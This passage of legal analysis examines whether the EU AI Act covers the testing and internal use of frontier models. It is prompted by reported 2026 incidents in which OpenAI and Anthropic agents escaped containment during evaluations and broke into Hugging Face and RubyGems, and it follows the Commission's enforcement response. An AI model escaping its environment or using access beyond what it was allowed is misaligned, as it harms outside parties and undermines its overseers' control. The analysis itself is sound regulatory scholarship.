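Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's escape from a simulated environment is very unlikely to meet that definition.

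Article 55(1)(b) suggests that the Act does reach models before release, because the systemic risks that providers must assess and mitigate include those from a model's development. That duty would achieve little if it began only after release.

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research before their release. On a literal reading, Article 55 therefore imposes no duties for a model that is still in testing.

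### Models that a company uses internally

A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. Safety researchers worry most about companies using models internally for AI research. If a model helps to design and train its successor, which then does the same, capabilities could improve faster than people can check them. The Code of Practice counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but the AI Act, unlike California's law, does not expressly mention internal use.

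Pistillo finds four ways to bring internal systems under Article 2(1):

1. *Putting into service* includes supplying a system for a company's "own use in the Union". If an American laboratory gave a coding agent to its staff in Dublin, that would arguably count.
2. *Placing on the market* means making something available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, and EU guidance on product rules understands commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Use inside a business might therefore qualify.
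3. *Deployers* in the EU fall within the Act wherever the system comes from. The Dublin office could be the deployer of an agent that its American parent had built.
4. *Output* that people use in the EU can bring a foreign system within the Act. This might apply if an agent in California produced research that colleagues in Dublin then used.

These arguments work better for systems than for models. Article 2(1) covers a general-purpose model only if a company places it on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. Pistillo acknowledges that the second argument stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that phrase and "putting into service". The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give the second argument some support, because they include using a model for internal processes among their examples of placing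 one on the market.

A more persuasive argument is that a laboratory's internal use of its own model can count as placing it on the market. A model needs tools, computing power and access to code before it can do useful research, and adding these turns it into an AI system. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The duties for models would then begin with internal use. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but exempt those built on the most powerful ones.

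The same recital also states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that training its next model is such a process. The Commission could reply that a company whose business is selling models cannot provide its product without training them. It could also rely on the condition about rights if an internal agent read strangers' private data, but by then the harm would have happened.

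The research exemption in Article 2(6) probably does not cover most internal use. Pistillo emphasises the words "specifically" and "sole", which suggest that a company must have built the model only for scientific research. Under Recital 25, other systems remain subject to the Act even if researchers use them. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify. If a laboratory built a separate model only for AI research, a court would have to decide whether improving a commercial product is "scientific" research, a term the Act does not define.

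Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers the internal use of models, except those built and used solely for scientific research. He reads Article 2(8) as excluding research and testing that take place before internal use. This exclusion is awkward for the Commission because the agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which may count as testing.

### Whether the Act covers testing

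Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal dispute public in October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell said that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent had entered service by escaping.

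The Act's text supports this view. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face for any purpose. Article 2(8) also names testing, whereas the argument for coverage relies on a single word in Article 55.

The companies' own rights strengthen the case, because EU law requires penalties to have a clear and foreseeable legal basis. A company that read Article 2(8) and concluded that its tests were exempt could fairly object if the Commission later fined it on a different reading. Developers might also run fewer demanding tests if every failure could lead to a fine, and testing is how they find out what their models can do.

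The Commission reads the duties much more broadly. It told Soares that they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the model is retired. Stan went further in August, reporting as settled that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

The best argument for the Commission depends on Pistillo's distinction between whether the Act covers a model that a company only ever uses internally and what a company must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. Article 55 is much more helpful on the second question. A company cannot properly evaluate a model and reduce its risks before launch if its duty to do so begins on launch day. As signatories of the Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable.

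On this argument, once a company sells a model in the EU, the Commission can examine how the company managed the risks of developing it. An escape during testing would be evidence that the company had managed those risks badly. Scannell's side could answer that "development" in Article 55 refers only to flaws that arise in training and remain in the finished product, such as a hidden tendency to deceive users. That reading is possible but narrow, because an escaped agent can cause serious harm whether or not the finished product has the same flaw.

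The Commission's argument is weaker if the company never releases the model. The company could keep a dangerous model for itself, or abandon it after an accident, and argue that it had never become its provider. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told Soares that a provider facing an order restricting a model's sale can say it has shut that model down and now uses a different one.

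An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This compromise is sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the text of the Act. Impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, whereas Article 2 depends on whether a company has placed something on that market. A model that escaped before release could harm the market without having been placed on it. The compromise would also let the Commission enforce the rules only after an escape, when the harm may already have happened.

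The Commission has the better argument about models that later go on sale in the EU, but Scannell has the better one about models that never do. Whether the Act applied to the two tests therefore depends largely on which models took part and what the companies did with them afterwards. According to Euronews, both incidents happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market.

### The Commission's response

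The first reaction was cautious. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Two days later the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

It first used them in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They went to many companies besides those whose models had escaped.

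On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the AI Office's scientific panel about the Commission's requests to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports from her remarks that the requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission was already asking about containment, which matters during testing as well as after release.

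The panel had met that day to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen also said the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", but did not name any companies.

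Euronews reported the same day that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient. The panel contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the office asked each company about:

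- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether the incidents had affected the EU
- what the company had since changed in its risk assessment, safety and security.

Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The questions suit the legal problem well. The answer about effects on the EU could establish the link to the European market that the unnamed official considered necessary. The answer about changes concerns what the companies do now, so the Commission could act on it without first proving that the Act covered a test in July.

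On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It had announced no proceedings by 6 December, when Stanciuc described Bloomberg's report.

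Some politicians and campaigners want faster enforcement. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, money or expertise. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to fine companies and remove models from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare. Such checks are particularly important for tests, since outsiders may learn of a failed test only if the developer discloses it or the victim notices.

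### Duties from 2025, powers from 2026

A separate problem is that the Commission could not yet enforce the duties for general-purpose models when the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic took place. The duties began in August 2025, after the Commission had ruled out a pause (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*), but its enforcement powers began a year later. Both companies had disclosed their break-ins by the end of July 2026. An association of small technology companies, quoted by Tech Policy Press, called the timing of the Hugging Face break-in "an uncomfortable coincidence".

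If the Act covered the tests, the companies already had to manage the risks. The delay affected who could enforce that duty, so the Commission can reasonably demand documents about earlier events to judge whether a company complies today.

Punishing the earlier events is much harder to justify. The Act's article on fines did not apply until 2 August 2026, and the Charter forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. EU courts have applied similar principles to large administrative fines, so a fine for the break-in itself would be vulnerable on appeal. The Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if a company's risk assessment or security remained inadequate after that date, or if the company gave misleading answers to the requests.

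The RubyGems case shows how the Commission has interpreted the duties. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required about the May incident. That position makes sense only if the reporting duty can cover an accident during testing. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but a company may report an incident out of caution without accepting that the law requires it to.

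### Whether the focus on rights caused the gap

The gap comes mainly from product-safety law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. Regulating at the point of sale makes sense for a lift, which is dangerous mostly once people ride in it, but a frontier model can act on the outside world while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

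Gori also mentions the EU's product liability directive, which lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. A laboratory could argue the same about an escaped agent. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the escape. Examining the provider's precautions is the better approach for a model that might evade human control, because the law should mainly require providers to prevent escapes.

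Human rights law applies whether or not a product has been put on the market. In the *Öneryıldız* case, for example, Turkey had to protect people who lived beside a rubbish tip. If an AI agent reads someone's private files, the intrusion is the same whether or not its developer has released it. The research exemption in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention therefore does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A similar limit in Article 2(8) of the Act would have made the Commission's case much easier.

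Putting rights first does not guarantee this result, however. Brazil's bill does so and still exempts development before release. Freedom of scientific research is itself a Charter right, and the AI Act's preamble cites it as a reason for the research exemption. But that freedom has limits, and a law that required secure containment for tests of dangerous capabilities while leaving ordinary research alone would probably be proportionate.

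The EU already regulates some laboratories in this way. A 2009 directive on genetically modified micro-organisms requires users to assess the risks, contain the organisms and notify the authorities, even if they sell nothing. If an escaped AI agent resembles an escaped virus, as the Commission suggests, this directive may be a better model for the rules than the law on toys.

### What would settle it

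The Court of Justice could settle the question if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic and the company appealed. The most useful case would concern a model that its developer had tested or used internally but never sold. The court would then have to decide whether "development" in Article 55 can override the exclusion in Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model.

The Commission has good reason to avoid that case, because it would be more likely to win if it accused a company of neglecting a model already on sale, failing to report an incident or answering a request incompletely. Winning on any of those grounds might improve safety at the company without settling whether the Act covers unreleased models. In the meantime, the Commission could publish guidelines on testing and internal use. Companies would then know what to expect, but the guidelines would not bind the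 court.

The European Parliament and Council could make the answer clearer by amending the Act to state that Article 2(8) does not exempt the testing or internal use of models above the compute threshold, and by changing the definition of a general-purpose model to match. Most university researchers would keep their exemption, since few could afford to train such a model. Pandit suggests that regulators should also specify what precautions they can demand, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

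Even then, a developer that sold nothing in Europe and had no staff or assets there would have little reason to comply.
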